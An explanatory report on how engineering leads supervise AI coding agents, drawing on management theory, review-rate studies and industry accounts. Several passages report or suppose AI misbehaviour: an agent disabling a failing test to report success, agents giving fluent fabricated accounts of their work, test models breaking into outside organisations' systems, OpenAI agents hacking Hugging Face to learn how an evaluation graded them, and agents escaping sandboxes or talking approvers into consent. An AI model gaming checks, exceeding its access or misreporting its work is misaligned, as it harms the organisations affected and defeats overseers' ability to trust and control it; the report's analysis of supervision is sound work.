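# Managing AI agents as a risk manager rather than an artisan: how engineering leads delegate work they cannot inspect in full

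## What changes when engineers supervise agents and no longer write the code?

A coding agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can edit files, run programs and carry a task through many steps. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes this loop. The model proposes an action, and the harness (the tools, instructions, rules and automatic checks around the model) carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model submits the task or the run ends. GitHub, where many programmers keep and discuss their code, reported that agents were proposing more than 17 million changes a month in June 2026. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of strain on how programmers check one another's work.

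Someone is still responsible for all this software, and this report calls that person the engineering lead, whether or not they hold a management title. Leads used to write some of the code and read most of the rest. Many now write almost none and read a fraction. They often compare the change to being promoted from engineer to manager, since a manager is also responsible for other people's work.

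### From a request to a release

A program starts as source code, which is text in a programming language. A product's codebase is all of its source code, and engineers measure it crudely in lines. They seldom edit the live product directly, and instead work on a copy. An engineer saves each batch of edits as a commit, then opens a pull request, which proposes a set of changes to the main codebase and shows the lines added and removed. In code review, someone other than the author reads those lines, comments on them, and approves them or sends them back. Once approved, the change merges into the main codebase.

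Tests are small programs that run the software and compare what happens with what should happen. A test for an online bookshop might order two books and check the total. Deployment puts the merged code on the machines that customers use. Teams often try the code first in staging, a private copy of the product. A mistake that passes every check and reaches users is called an escaped defect.

According to Treude and Baltes, a pull request has five roles. It groups changes so that a team can test and merge them together, gives reviewers a place to inspect them, records why the team accepted or rejected them, records who proposed and who approved them, and lets outsiders without editing rights propose changes. A team that stops reading every line therefore loses only part of what the pull request provides. Treude and Baltes also reviewed responses to agents, and most of these keep the pull request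 in some form.

### One change, handled twice

Take an invented example. An online shop wants customers to be able to correct a delivery address after they have ordered.

An artisan here means an engineer who controls quality by personally making or reading every part of the work. The artisan talks to the warehouse staff, writes about 200 lines over a day or two, reads them through and opens a pull request. The next steps resemble the procedure in Google's book on engineering practice. Automatic checks first catch mechanical faults. A colleague then reads the change and asks what happens if the parcel has already left, so the author adds a rule and a test for that case. Google requires a colleague's approval that the code is correct and understandable, a code owner's approval that it belongs in that part of the codebase, and a third approval for style, though one person often gives all three.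 It advises keeping a small change to about 200 lines and expects a first response within a working day. Because the change is small, an engineer can easily undo the release in a single step if it goes wrong. By the end, at least two people have read every line and could explain it.

A risk manager is a lead who concentrates limited attention where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm, and accepts some defects elsewhere. The lead writes a one-page description of the desired result and gives it to an agent. Within the hour the agent returns 1,900 lines: a form, changes to the database, confirmation emails, tests, and some unrequested tidying of neighbouring code. The lead first looks for ways the feature could hurt someone. A thief who has broken into an account could redirect a parcel, or a mistake in the database code could show one customer another customer's address. Perhaps 150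 lines involve those two risks, and the lead reads all of them. To check the other 1,750, the lead opens a few files at random, tries the feature in staging with an order that has already left the warehouse, and releases it to a small share of customers, with a switch to turn it off. The lead knows that a clumsy sentence in one of the emails may get through, but would rather fix it after a complaint than spend an afternoon looking for it.

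A risk manager decides beforehand roughly where defects may escape, whereas an artisan treats any escaped defect as a lapse. The risk manager's decision can be wrong. For example, the real danger may have been in the tidied code, which nobody read because it was considered safe.

### The comparison with promotion

Engineers without staff of their own go by the name "individual contributors", and the case for the comparison is that the name no longer fits people who direct several agents at once, correct their work and answer for the outcome. Torosyan (2026), in *There is too much*, makes the case from experience. After becoming a manager at SoundCloud, the music-streaming company, Torosyan tried to follow every pull request and every decision and did all of it badly. Engineers who work with agents now make the same complaints, and Torosyan lists what the two jobs share:

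- They answer for output they did not personally produce.
- They review and steer all day and make very little.
- They have more work in progress than they can hold in their heads.
- They sign off on things they do not fully control or understand.
- They grieve for the craft that made them good in the first place.

Torosyan therefore distinguishes owning code from writing it. Owning code means knowing where it is likely to break and what to do when it does. An engineer can own code without having written it, but must have some understanding of it, because "you cannot own code you refuse to understand." As in the delivery example, Torosyan advises engineers to read line by line any code whose failure would wake them at three in the morning, and to read only a sample of code that rarely runs and is easy to reverse. Torosyan took about five years to adjust, and employers are not giving engineers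 that much time now.

In *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (2026), the engineer and author Addy Osmani argues that the skills of a good technical manager transfer directly to supervising agents. These include writing a clear brief, deciding what to delegate, checking early, and asking for short written updates. He has in mind engineers who supervise many agents at once. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described running five sessions on his own machine and another five to ten in a web browser. *What do managers even do now?* (2026), an essay by a manager, proposes building systems that let an engineer be "responsible for what you shipped without being in the details of it".

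These three arguments rest on work experience, not on measurements of whether people who have managed staff get better results from agents. Agents also differ from employees in ways that limit the comparison. The strongest part of the comparison is that a lead is answerable for more work than one person can inspect, which can be checked with arithmetic.

### Why a lead cannot read it all

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) attributes reviewers' past ability to keep up with new code to luck, because juniors wrote slowly enough for seniors to read everything they produced. People read no faster than before, but agents now write code faster than people can read it.

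*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 practitioners at 12 organisations, held between February and May 2026, and a later survey of 80 more. One interviewee recalled that a week's commits had grown from a few hundred lines to 10,000 or 20,000. "There is really no way to read it," they said, adding that people had started to give up. Another described a backlog of pull requests that colleagues had produced quickly and nobody had reviewed.

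How long would reading take? The usual guideline for careful review is 200 to 400 lines an hour, and its two ends have different origins. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs, 371 and 246 of them, and found that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate for one person's review. The upper end matches a 2006 study at Cisco Systems, which appeared in summary on CMCrossroads. There 50 developers reviewed every change for ten months, 2,500 reviews in all, and the study put the sensible limit at 400 to 500 lines an hour, in sittings of no more than 60 to 90 minutes. (Smart Bear, which sold the review tool that Cisco used, did the analysis.)

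| Lines in a week | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 50 |
| 15,000 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 20,000 | 50 | 100 |

One careful reader would need one to two working weeks to review 15,000 lines, the middle of the interviewee's range. Nobody can concentrate for that long, and a lead who managed two good hours of review every working day would cover 2,000 to 4,000 lines in a week, or roughly 13 to 27% of the total.

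Sharing the reading among colleagues does little to reduce each person's load, because the colleagues have agents too. In a team of ten where each person's agents produce 15,000 lines a week, each person still has to read 15,000 lines of somebody else's code. Skimming doesn't solve the problem either. The Cisco study concluded that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all, so anyone who finishes 15,000 lines in less than 15 hours probably hasn't reviewed them in any useful sense.

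The estimate is rough. Both studies were of code that people wrote long before agents, and a reader can pass quickly over a thousand lines that rename one thing. But practitioners who spoke to Lyu and colleagues found agents' code harder to follow than its volume alone suggests. They described extremely long functions and, in one case, a thousand lines that duplicated existing code without replacing it. Even at double the guideline speed, 15,000 lines would take roughly 19 to 37 hours.

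A more serious doubt is whether 15,000 lines is typical. The figure is one person's recollection, and the interviewee did not say whose commits it covered. All 20 interviewees build coding agents for a living, and 15 worked at large technology companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports less extreme results from a broader survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. A 25% increase strains a review process without making it impossible, although the count doesn't show how much larger each pull request has become. Still, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

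Engineers missed defects even when they read all the code. Kemerer and Paulk found that code reviews done at a careful pace identified more than half of the defects, which leaves a large share for tests and users to find. The artisan was already accepting some risk, mostly without having to choose where to accept it.

The evidence on how AI use changes code review is mixed. Faros AI, which sells analytics on developers' work, compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers. According to Treude and Baltes, it found that the median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5% between the two periods, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. They caution that a review done in conversation with an agent leaves no trace on the pull request, so it looks like no review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports the opposite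 trend in public GitHub projects, where the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for people's pull requests.

That decline is evidence against the idea that teams simply stop reviewing. But it covers only traces of review, and a single comment on a 2,000-line change counts as a trace. Projects that merged some work unreviewed skipped review for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their restructurings and 25% of their bug fixes, whereas the rate for human authors hardly varied with the type of change. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* interprets this as projects choosing what to review by perceived risk. If so, many projects had begun to act as risk managers by early 2026.

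### From permission prompts to four kinds of attention

When Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, the agent kept stopping to ask for approval before it acted. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, which Willison (2026) published in July, Cat Wu remembers reading every one of these permission prompts "extremely carefully" and often refusing. In the same conversation, she describes whole features that the agent now completes from a single request. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar can barely recall pressing "allow", though named owners on the team still read the most critical changes by hand. Wu and Shihipar have a product to promote, and their team is surely ahead of most, but in seventeen months what a person approved grew from a single action to a finished piece of work. A lead who reads every pull request, like the artisan in the delivery example, already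 approves work in much larger pieces than Wu did in early 2025.

What should a lead do with the attention this frees? Osmani (2026), in *Own the Outer Loop*, the text of a conference talk, separates an inner loop, in which agents investigate, write, verify and repeat, from the human work around it. He names four places for people:

- **Constraints.** People set the inputs, instructions and design rules, and the conditions that must always hold. In the delivery example, one such condition is that no address changes after dispatch.
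- **Sampling.** People decide how much of the output to inspect.
- **Audit.** People decide what evidence to keep, and check that the record would be of use if something went wrong.
- **Ownership.** People decide which part of the boundary between the agents' work and the live product each of them answers for.

Somebody at that boundary gives what Osmani calls a verdict: ship the change, block it, redirect it, narrow it, add a safeguard or reject it. The list is useful as a division of labour, but it does not cover how large a sample a lead should take or what evidence would be enough. The talk also includes no trial of the arrangement.

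### Making, reading and deciding

Engineering leads have given up writing code more completely than they have given up reading it or deciding whether it ships. One practitioner whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed had not written a line in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000. Figures from public projects suggest that leads have given up reading code only partly and unevenly. Most leads still decide what ships, although some teams now let automatic review decide whether low-risk changes ship.

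Ferris and Bonilla document a case in which writing code, reading it and deciding whether to release it were almost completely separate. An operator with no training in software engineering used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice, covering scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. She could not have written the code or realistically read it line by line. One agent wrote it and others reviewed it. She approved the plan for each feature, tried the result in staging and gave explicit approval before anything reached the live system, where the agents had no access to real data. The case covers one operator and one platform, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that her method produced fewer defects. It does show that a person can still decide what to release without writing or reading the code, but the decision then depends on other checks. She could open a page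 in staging and judge whether it worked, but she could not see whether a backup was usable. Several of the automatic monitors she relied on for that turned out to confirm only that intermediate steps had taken place.

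## How far does experience of managing people carry over to agents?

Managers were responsible for work they could not fully inspect long before coding agents existed. A hospital director cannot repeat the surgeons' operations, and the head of a bank cannot recheck every trade. Some managers wrote down what worked for them, while economists and organisation theorists studied when a boss can check work at all. They were all writing about managing people, and part of their advice depends on the workers being human.

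### Delegating, meddling and abdicating

In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, then president of the chip maker Intel, measured managers by the output of the people they supervise or influence. A manager who wants more output has to delegate, but Grove warned that "delegation without follow-through is abdication". The manager stays responsible for the task, and Grove saw monitoring as the only practical way to ensure the result.

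Checking can also go too far. Grove called it meddling when a supervisor who knows the work better takes over and dictates each step. After this happens many times, subordinates show less initiative and bring their problems back to the supervisor. If they expect the supervisor to check everything, they stop feeling responsible for their own work.

Grove's advice on how to check work came from the factory floor. An inspector can hold all the material at a gate until the tests are complete, or test a sample while the rest moves on. Grove leaned towards sampling where experience gave no reason to expect big problems. Under what he called variable inspection, the factory inspects less often after weeks without a fault, and more often when faults appear, until quality recovers. He thought managers should likewise look into a subordinate's work in depth at random moments and otherwise leave it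 alone. He made an exception for anything whose failure could be disastrous for the customer, such as a component in a heart pacemaker. He also wanted checks to come early, such as on the rough draft of a report, because a mistake wastes the least work if it is caught before anyone has built on it.

How closely a manager should supervise someone depends on that person's "task-relevant maturity", Grove's term for a combination of drive to achieve, readiness to take responsibility, education, training and experience. It is specific to each task.

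| Task-relevant maturity | What the manager does |
|---|---|
| Low | Says what to do, when and how |
| Medium | Talks the work through in both directions, with support and reasons |
| High | Agrees the objectives, then monitors |

Intel once moved an excellent sales manager into a factory job of similar size, and he floundered. His general competence had not changed, but he had almost no experience of the new task. Grove admitted that the company should have foreseen this.

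Grove's advice to match supervision to the task carries over well to agents. The same agent may need little supervision when it fixes bugs in a popular web framework and step-by-step direction when it works on a company's own billing rules. Grove also told managers to delegate the work they know best, because they can monitor it most easily, and warned that this would feel unnatural. That advice carries over too, though engineers may not like it. An engineer who knows databases will be tempted to keep the database work and give an agent the unfamiliar web pages, where the engineer is least able to recognise a bad result.

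Grove drew on his experience at Intel, but one of his examples shows how much his kind of sampling relies on people's fear of being caught. The American embassy in London was processing about a million British visa applications a year and approving 98% of them. Grove proposed that officials check only a sample, but thoroughly, much as tax audits keep most taxpayers honest although nobody examines every return. But the embassy was refusing about 20,000 applications a year, and checking a random sample would let most of those applicants through. The scheme protects the border only if the prospect of a check deters people who would fail it. A lead can't count on that effect with an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last audit. Sampling an agent's work still shows where mistakes occur, but it may not prevent them.

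### When a manager can check the steps or the result

Grove mostly assumed that managers who inspect work can tell whether it is good. The organisation theorist William Ouchi examined when that is true in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). He sorted work by whether the manager knows which steps lead to a good result and whether anyone can measure the output. This table uses Ouchi's forms of control, with software tasks added as examples.

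| | Output is easy to measure | Output is hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager understands the process** | Check the steps or the output. *Task: move a program to the next version of a common library* | Check the steps. *Task: erase one customer's personal data from every system* |
| **Manager does not understand the process** | Check the output. *Task: make a slow search page faster* | Rely on shared values, which Ouchi called "clan" control. *Task: divide a large codebase so that it stays easy to change* |

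A lead who doesn't know how to speed up a search page can still check the result by timing the page before and after. When an agent erases customer data, it is very hard to prove that no copy survives, but the lead can check the steps by listing the systems that hold the data and confirming that the agent dealt with each one. The lead can check both the steps and the result of the library upgrade, because the steps are familiar and the program either runs or doesn't.

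Managers can't judge how well someone has divided up a codebase by checking the method, because no method guarantees a good division, or by measuring the results, because those of a bad division may take years to appear. Ouchi's example of such work was a research laboratory. Managers there choose people carefully, spend a long time teaching them shared values, and then trust them to act on those values when nobody can measure what they do.

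That form of control carries over worst. As the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) points out in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots*, employees go through recruitment, training and gradual promotion, and develop judgement along the way, whereas an agent normally doesn't. The company that trained the model shaped its behaviour, but the lead took no part in that training. The lead can add written design rules, but if rules could capture the important qualities of a design, the task would belong in another cell. Leads therefore have most reason to do such work themselves or read it closely. They can sometimes also make the output measurable. For example, they could check part of the data task's output by planting a fictitious customer in every system and searching for the name after the deletion.

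### Effort that the boss cannot see

Economists study the same difficulty as a problem of pay. They call it the "principal-agent problem", where the principal is the boss and the agent is the worker. This section uses "boss" and "worker" because "agent" already refers to an AI agent.

In Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the boss sees a worker's result, which depends on both effort and luck, but can't see the effort. A fixed wage gives the worker no reason to try harder, while pay that depends entirely on the result makes the worker bear all the bad luck. The best contract is a compromise between the two.

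Holmström also showed that the boss should use a second piece of evidence, y, if it adds information about effort that x does not already contain. y is useless only if the probability of seeing x and y together, given effort a, can be split into g(x, a) × h(x, y), where the factor that depends on effort does not involve y. If a salesperson's figures double in the month that a rival shop closes, the boss should take the closure into account because it helps separate luck from effort.

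Software has similar cases. Two agents might each report that all tests pass, one because it fixed the fault and the other because it disabled the failing test. A lead can tell them apart by checking which files each agent changed. Looking only at the result ignores useful evidence, even if reading all of it would take too long.

Holmström and Paul Milgrom extended the theory to jobs with several parts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Schoolteachers were one of their examples. If a school pays for test scores, teachers have a reason to spend time on what the test covers and less on curiosity or clear writing. For two tasks, only one of which the boss can measure, the best bonus on the measured task is

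b = (V₁ − kV₂) / (1 + R)

V₁ and V₂ are the values to the boss of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. R grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk. The important term is k, which reflects how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other. If V₁ is 10, V₂ is 8 and we ignore R, the best bonus is 10 when the tasks don't compete and k is 0. It falls to 6 at k = 0.5 and to 2 at k = 1. If the unmeasured task is also worth 10 and k is 1, the boss should pay a flat wage, with no bonus for the measured task.

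Coding agents aren't paid, but developers reward models during training, often for results that a computer can score. A lead who asks only for passing tests has named one measured task and left out others, such as writing code that colleagues can follow. The tradeoff between these tasks may be less severe for agents than for people, because much of k comes from the limits of a working day, and an agent can spend another ten minutes on readability without taking them from anything important. This only helps with qualities that the lead thinks to ask for.

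### Barings Bank

Nick Leeson traded futures in Singapore for Barings, a London bank more than 200 years old. He also effectively controlled the local back office, which records trades and settles payments. In most banks, back-office clerks are a check on the trader because they have no stake in his bets and keep their own record of what he did. With control of those records, Leeson put losing trades in an account numbered 88888 and reported profits to London. According to the official inquiry by Britain's Board of Banking Supervision, the hidden losses were about £208 million at the end of 1994. Two months later they had reached £827 million, and the bank collapsed.

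Leeson's managers delegated work to him but neglected their responsibility for overseeing it. According to Spinellis, unclear reporting lines left nobody clearly responsible for supervising him, and the inquiry blamed management for failing to understand the business, separate duties, set up controls and act on warnings. In 1994, the bank's own auditors had warned about his double role.

Barings also shows a weakness in variable inspection. Grove advised managers to check less as a subordinate's record improves, but Leeson had produced his own excellent record. A manager can safely check less only if the evidence of good work comes from a source the worker does not control.

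An agent that writes a feature, writes its tests and then reports that they pass is, like Leeson, both doing the work and checking it. Even with no motive to deceive, it can misunderstand the rule about parcels that have already left the warehouse and build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, which will then pass. Separating these duties is easy with agents, because a second agent can write the tests without access to the first one's code. But a bank divides the duties between different people, whereas a second copy of the same model may misread the rule in the same way as the first.

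### Where an agent differs from an employee

An employee who hears in March that customers hate a certain kind of email will usually remember it in June. Spinellis writes that agents don't normally keep dependable memories of past work, so a correction lasts only if the lead writes it into the harness. This makes it harder to supervise work that calls for judgement, which people learn from examples and can seldom put into words. But simple rules are easier to teach to agents than to people, because one sentence in the instructions reaches every later run, whereas each new employee has to learn the rule separately.

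Agents also have no job to lose and no reputation among colleagues. Employees who care about the outcome give a company much unofficial protection when they hesitate, object or point out that an instruction is formally correct but makes no sense. Spinellis thinks an agent is often unlikely to do any of this, so a lead has to anticipate more problems. In return, the lead gains the smaller advantage of being able to reject a fifth draft without discouraging anyone. Most of the harm that Grove saw in meddling also disappears, and the main drawback of directing an agent closely is the time it takes the lead.

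It is unsafe to assume that an agent that has done difficult work can also do easier related work, though managers generally assume this of people they have watched. A 2026 progress report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, describes agents recreating complex programs without seeing the source code, a task that would take people weeks. Yet the founder of the RavenDB database, in *15+ years of working with coding agents*, compares an agent to a junior developer who is also a savant. It has read everything, but it can misread what the user meant and produce work that is "confidently and completely broken". Both accounts can be true because an agent recreating a program can check its version against the original's behaviour, but has no similar way to check what a user meant. Uneven skill makes supervision harder, because a lead can infer little from one kind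 of task to another and has to build up a record for each.

Agents work much faster than people, which makes their mistakes harder to stop but easier to correct. An agent can make thousands of changes before a person would finish one, as Spinellis notes, so a lead who waits for the weekly meeting to ask about progress will be far too late. RavenDB's founder used to review colleagues' code days after discussing it with them. An agent returns its work in the time it takes to get coffee, so he still remembers the whole problem and can see when the work has drifted. This benefit is greatest with one agent at a time, because a lead with a dozen sessions open will have forgotten the details of most of them by the time they return.

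No manager of people has had to deal with identical copies. Suppose that ten engineers each have an independent 5% chance of misreading an unclear rule about refunds. There is a 40% chance that at least one of them gets it wrong, but almost no chance that they all do, and colleagues who disagree tend to discover that the rule is unclear. Ten copies of one model with the same instructions could share a single 5% chance, so that usually none of them gets it wrong, but occasionally all ten do, in the same way. Both groups average half a mistake, so the average would not reveal the difference. Real copies fall somewhere in between, since their work varies from run to run. Shared mistakes make supervision harder until somebody finds them and easier afterwards, when the lead knows what to search for and can correct every copy with one instruction.

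A provider can also replace the model behind a team's agents overnight without changing its name, whereas a company's engineers do not all leave at once. Organisations that rely on someone else's model risk what Spinellis calls silent changes in behaviour, as well as in price, availability and the handling of data. Grove warned that a person's task-relevant maturity drops when the job changes. When the model changes, the old record is just as unreliable, even though the job is the same. This makes supervision harder, but a lead can give the new model fifty of last month's tasks and compare its work with what the team accepted, which no employer can do with a new recruit.

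The last difference is that an agent's account of its own work is less reliable than an employee's. When a subordinate at Intel asked to buy expensive equipment, Grove asked pointed questions instead of repeating the analysis, and approved the request if the answers convinced him. That works because most people find it hard to give detailed, coherent answers about something they haven't thought through. Agents produce such answers easily, whether or not their work is sound. Spinellis argues that people have learned to recognise evasion and inexperience in each other, but not fabricated evidence or fluent reasoning from a false premise.

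The record of what an agent did is much more useful. In September 2026, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* described a search through about 481 million transcripts of its models' activity. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's AI model, then reviewed those. No employer has records of its staff on that scale. But people could not have read that many transcripts, and an earlier search of about 141,000 had overlooked a group that contained one of the incidents. Logs make supervision easier only if the lead keeps them and has a reliable way to search them.

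### Manager, principal engineer or tool user?

The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes the most confident case for applying methods of supervising people to agents in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* (2025). He argues that people have always delegated to others who might pursue their own ends, and that societies have developed methods of supervision that are imperfect but good enough for most purposes. When Lee tried Claude Code, he found its permission prompts nearly useless because he often didn't understand the commands he was approving and soon gave blanket permission for many of them. He prefers to control what an agent can access and to review the finished work before release.

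He thinks some of these methods work better on agents than on people. Security specialists advise giving everyone access only to what their job requires, a rule known as least privilege. It is hard to apply strictly to employees, who do many different things in a week and lose time whenever they lack access to something they need. With agents, the lead can run a fresh copy for each task in a sandbox, a sealed-off virtual computer that contains only what the task needs. If the result is bad, the lead can delete the copy and start again with different instructions.

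Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, reach a similar view from Anthropic's account of building a research tool out of many agents. The company advised giving agents a clear objective, describing the expected output, suggesting tools and setting boundaries, much as a management textbook would. They also cite a Microsoft system that had as many as five teams of agents race to complete the same task. Five teams finished about twice as fast as one, for about twice the computing cost. Few managers would give five employees the same job and discard four of the results. However, both examples come from the companies that built the systems, and neither tests whether experienced managers do better with agents than other people do.

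The main objection to Lee's essay, made in a reader's comment, is that a sandbox works only if the agent can't break out of it, and human approval works only if the agent can't talk people into approving. Lee had in effect already replied by saying that he doesn't believe in superintelligence. His argument is also weaker for software. He expects human review to survive competition partly because plans take so long to carry out. A factory takes months to build, so a week spent on the blueprint hardly matters. But software can go live minutes after approval, so a week's review could be most of the delay.

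Events in 2026 supported Lee's methods more than his confidence. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, models taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner broke into other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. At OpenAI, hundreds of agents got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, judge that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They admit that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also think that control will need much more research as agents improve, so a sandbox that works today may not contain later models.

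Some engineering managers accept most of this but still object to the word "manager". They say the hard part of managing people is the part that takes years: careers, motivation, trust, and the moral weight of power over someone's livelihood. In their view, none of this applies to agents, and an engineer with several agents is more like a principal engineer, a senior technical expert who sets direction and standards for colleagues without being their boss. The distinction matters for training, because a course on difficult conversations won't help anyone direct agents. And if directing agents is called management, engineers who never wanted to manage people may conclude that their profession has no place for them.

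The disagreement with Grove is smaller than it looks. He counted specialists, including engineers, as middle managers if they influence other people's work through what they know, even if they supervise nobody. So his rules about checking apply to principal engineers as well as department heads. The skills that don't carry over to agents are mostly those in his chapters on motivation, performance reviews and pay.

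Others would drop the comparison with colleagues and treat agents as tools. A team can start twenty agents and delete them within hours, so giving them places on an organisation chart is pointless. Calling them tools also keeps responsibility with the people who use them. The tool comparison is less helpful for supervision. Programmers trust a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, without reading its output because it follows fixed rules and decades of use have exposed most of its faults. An agent decides things that nobody specified, such as whether to tidy the neighbouring code in the delivery example, and may decide differently next time. Somebody has to review those decisions, and Grove and Ouchi offer more guidance on how to do that than a tool's manual does.

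### Trusting an agent because it is reliable, or because it is limited

Suppose a shop owner gives a new assistant the key to the stockroom and isn't worried about the safe. The assistant may be honest, the safe may be locked, or the assistant may not know how to open it. The safe is untouched in all three cases, but the owner would want to know which applies before training the assistant as a locksmith.

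METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic's models raises that question for AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts against what its developers intend. In it, Anthropic first claims that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning that they probably could not do much harm unnoticed. It then makes claims about the models' tendencies, and finally claims that safeguards, including pull request reviews, sandboxes and automatic monitoring, would probably limit the damage.

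Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

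The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They were also judging the risk of catastrophe rather than everyday errors such as a wrong invoice total, so a model that is quite safe in their sense can still write poor code every day.

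Still, the reasoning matters to an engineering lead, because models' inability doesn't last. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which rated the risk as very low but not negligible. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a commentary for security specialists. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that kind of risk.

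One of Grove's rules is to check people less as they become more skilled at a task, because the manager has watched their skill and sense of responsibility grow together. The rule reverses if a lead trusts an agent mainly because it can't do much damage. A more capable model removes that reason for trust, even though its everyday work improves. Suppose a team stopped reading an agent's small fixes to the team's deployment scripts because last year's model could barely follow those scripts. When a better model arrives, the team needs either evidence that it behaves well on such scripts or a limit that doesn't depend on its weakness, such as an account without permission to deploy.

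## What does a lead settle before handing the work over?

Before an agent starts work, a lead should decide which task to hand over, what would count as a correct result, what plan to follow, whether the agent may deploy, and which rules it must not be able to break. An artisan can settle many of these questions while writing the code. If a lead leaves them open, the agent settles them, and the lead may never notice that there was anything to decide.

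### Choosing work on which nothing else depends

Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, broke his hand and had Claude write all his code for the two months he was in a cast. He described a larger delegation in a talk that Anthropic filmed in May 2025, according to the technology site devtake. The talk's title, *Vibe coding in prod* in Sozai's transcript, uses Andrej Karpathy's term for letting AI write software while you forget that the code exists. Schluntz's version for serious products is to "forget that the code exists but not that the product exists".

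He and his colleagues had merged a change of about 22,000 lines, largely written by Claude, into the codebase Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. One person reading 200 to 400 lines an hour would need 55 to 110 hours to read the whole change. The team read only part of it closely, and chose that part by asking what other code would build on it.

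Schluntz compares a codebase to a tree. Its "leaf nodes" are end features that no other code uses, while the trunk and branches support everything else. Most of the change was in leaf nodes that the team did not expect to alter soon. According to Don's *How to Vibe Code in Production Without Breaking Everything*, a summary of the talk, people still reviewed the core parts heavily because later work would extend them.

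Schluntz draws the line there because of technical debt, meaning shortcuts and muddled structure that work today but make later changes slow. He points out that a chief executive can test an accountant's report by checking a few figures she understands, and a product manager can try a feature without reading its code. He knows of no such check for technical debt, which only someone who understands the code can see, so he keeps the unchecked debt where it will do the least damage. Ouchi's table has the same gap for work where a manager can check neither the steps nor the output.

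*From code writers to system designers and verifiers*, a commentary on the talk, gives the example of a website where people control the shared library of components, such as buttons, and agents build separate features from it. In the online shop, a page for choosing gift wrap is a leaf, and if it is badly built, it annoys whoever has to change it next. The function that adds up an order is not a leaf. The checkout, refunds and invoices all use it, so building it badly slows down work on all three.

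Counting dependencies shows how far bad structure can spread, but not how much harm a fault can do. The form for changing a delivery address is also a leaf, and a thief could exploit a fault in it to steal parcels. When a listener asked Schluntz about vibe-coded apps that had exposed people's data, he answered that his team's system ran entirely offline. Most leads' systems don't, so they need to ask separately who a fault could hurt. They also need to notice when other code will start to depend on a leaf. If another team decides to build a gift registry on top of the gift-wrap page, somebody should read the page's code first.

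Schluntz expected the protected core to shrink as models improved, and he already trusted the Claude 4 models, which had been available inside Anthropic for a week or two, much more than their predecessor. Fourteen months later, the core had not disappeared. According to Willison's conversation with the Claude Code team, the system prompt was one of the parts that still had a code owner, a named person who must approve any change. The system prompt is the standing text that instructs the model, and its wording can affect everything the product does.

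### Stating what a correct result looks like

The parts of the 22,000 lines that nobody read closely still had to work. Schluntz's team designed the system so that people could easily verify its inputs and outputs, and designed stress tests, which run a system hard or for a long time to see whether it stays stable. Both are much easier to arrange before the code exists. Suppose an agent builds a price calculator for the shop. The brief can require the calculator to list each item, discount and tax, so that anyone can check the total with a pocket calculator. If it returned only the total, a lead who doubted the result would have to read the code.

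For ordinary features, Schluntz often asks Claude for just three end-to-end tests, which run a feature from start to finish as a user would. One covers the case where everything goes right, and the other two cover errors that he names. For the delivery form, the tests might cover an order still in the warehouse, an order that has already left, and an address in a country where the shop doesn't deliver. He finds that without this instruction, Claude tends to write tests too closely tied to the details of its own code. He often reads the tests before any other code, and sometimes they are the only code he reads.

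The team was as confident in the merged change as in any other, but Schluntz did not say how many defects turned up later. His account is good evidence that a team can arrange work this way, but weaker evidence that the resulting code was as sound as code that people had read.

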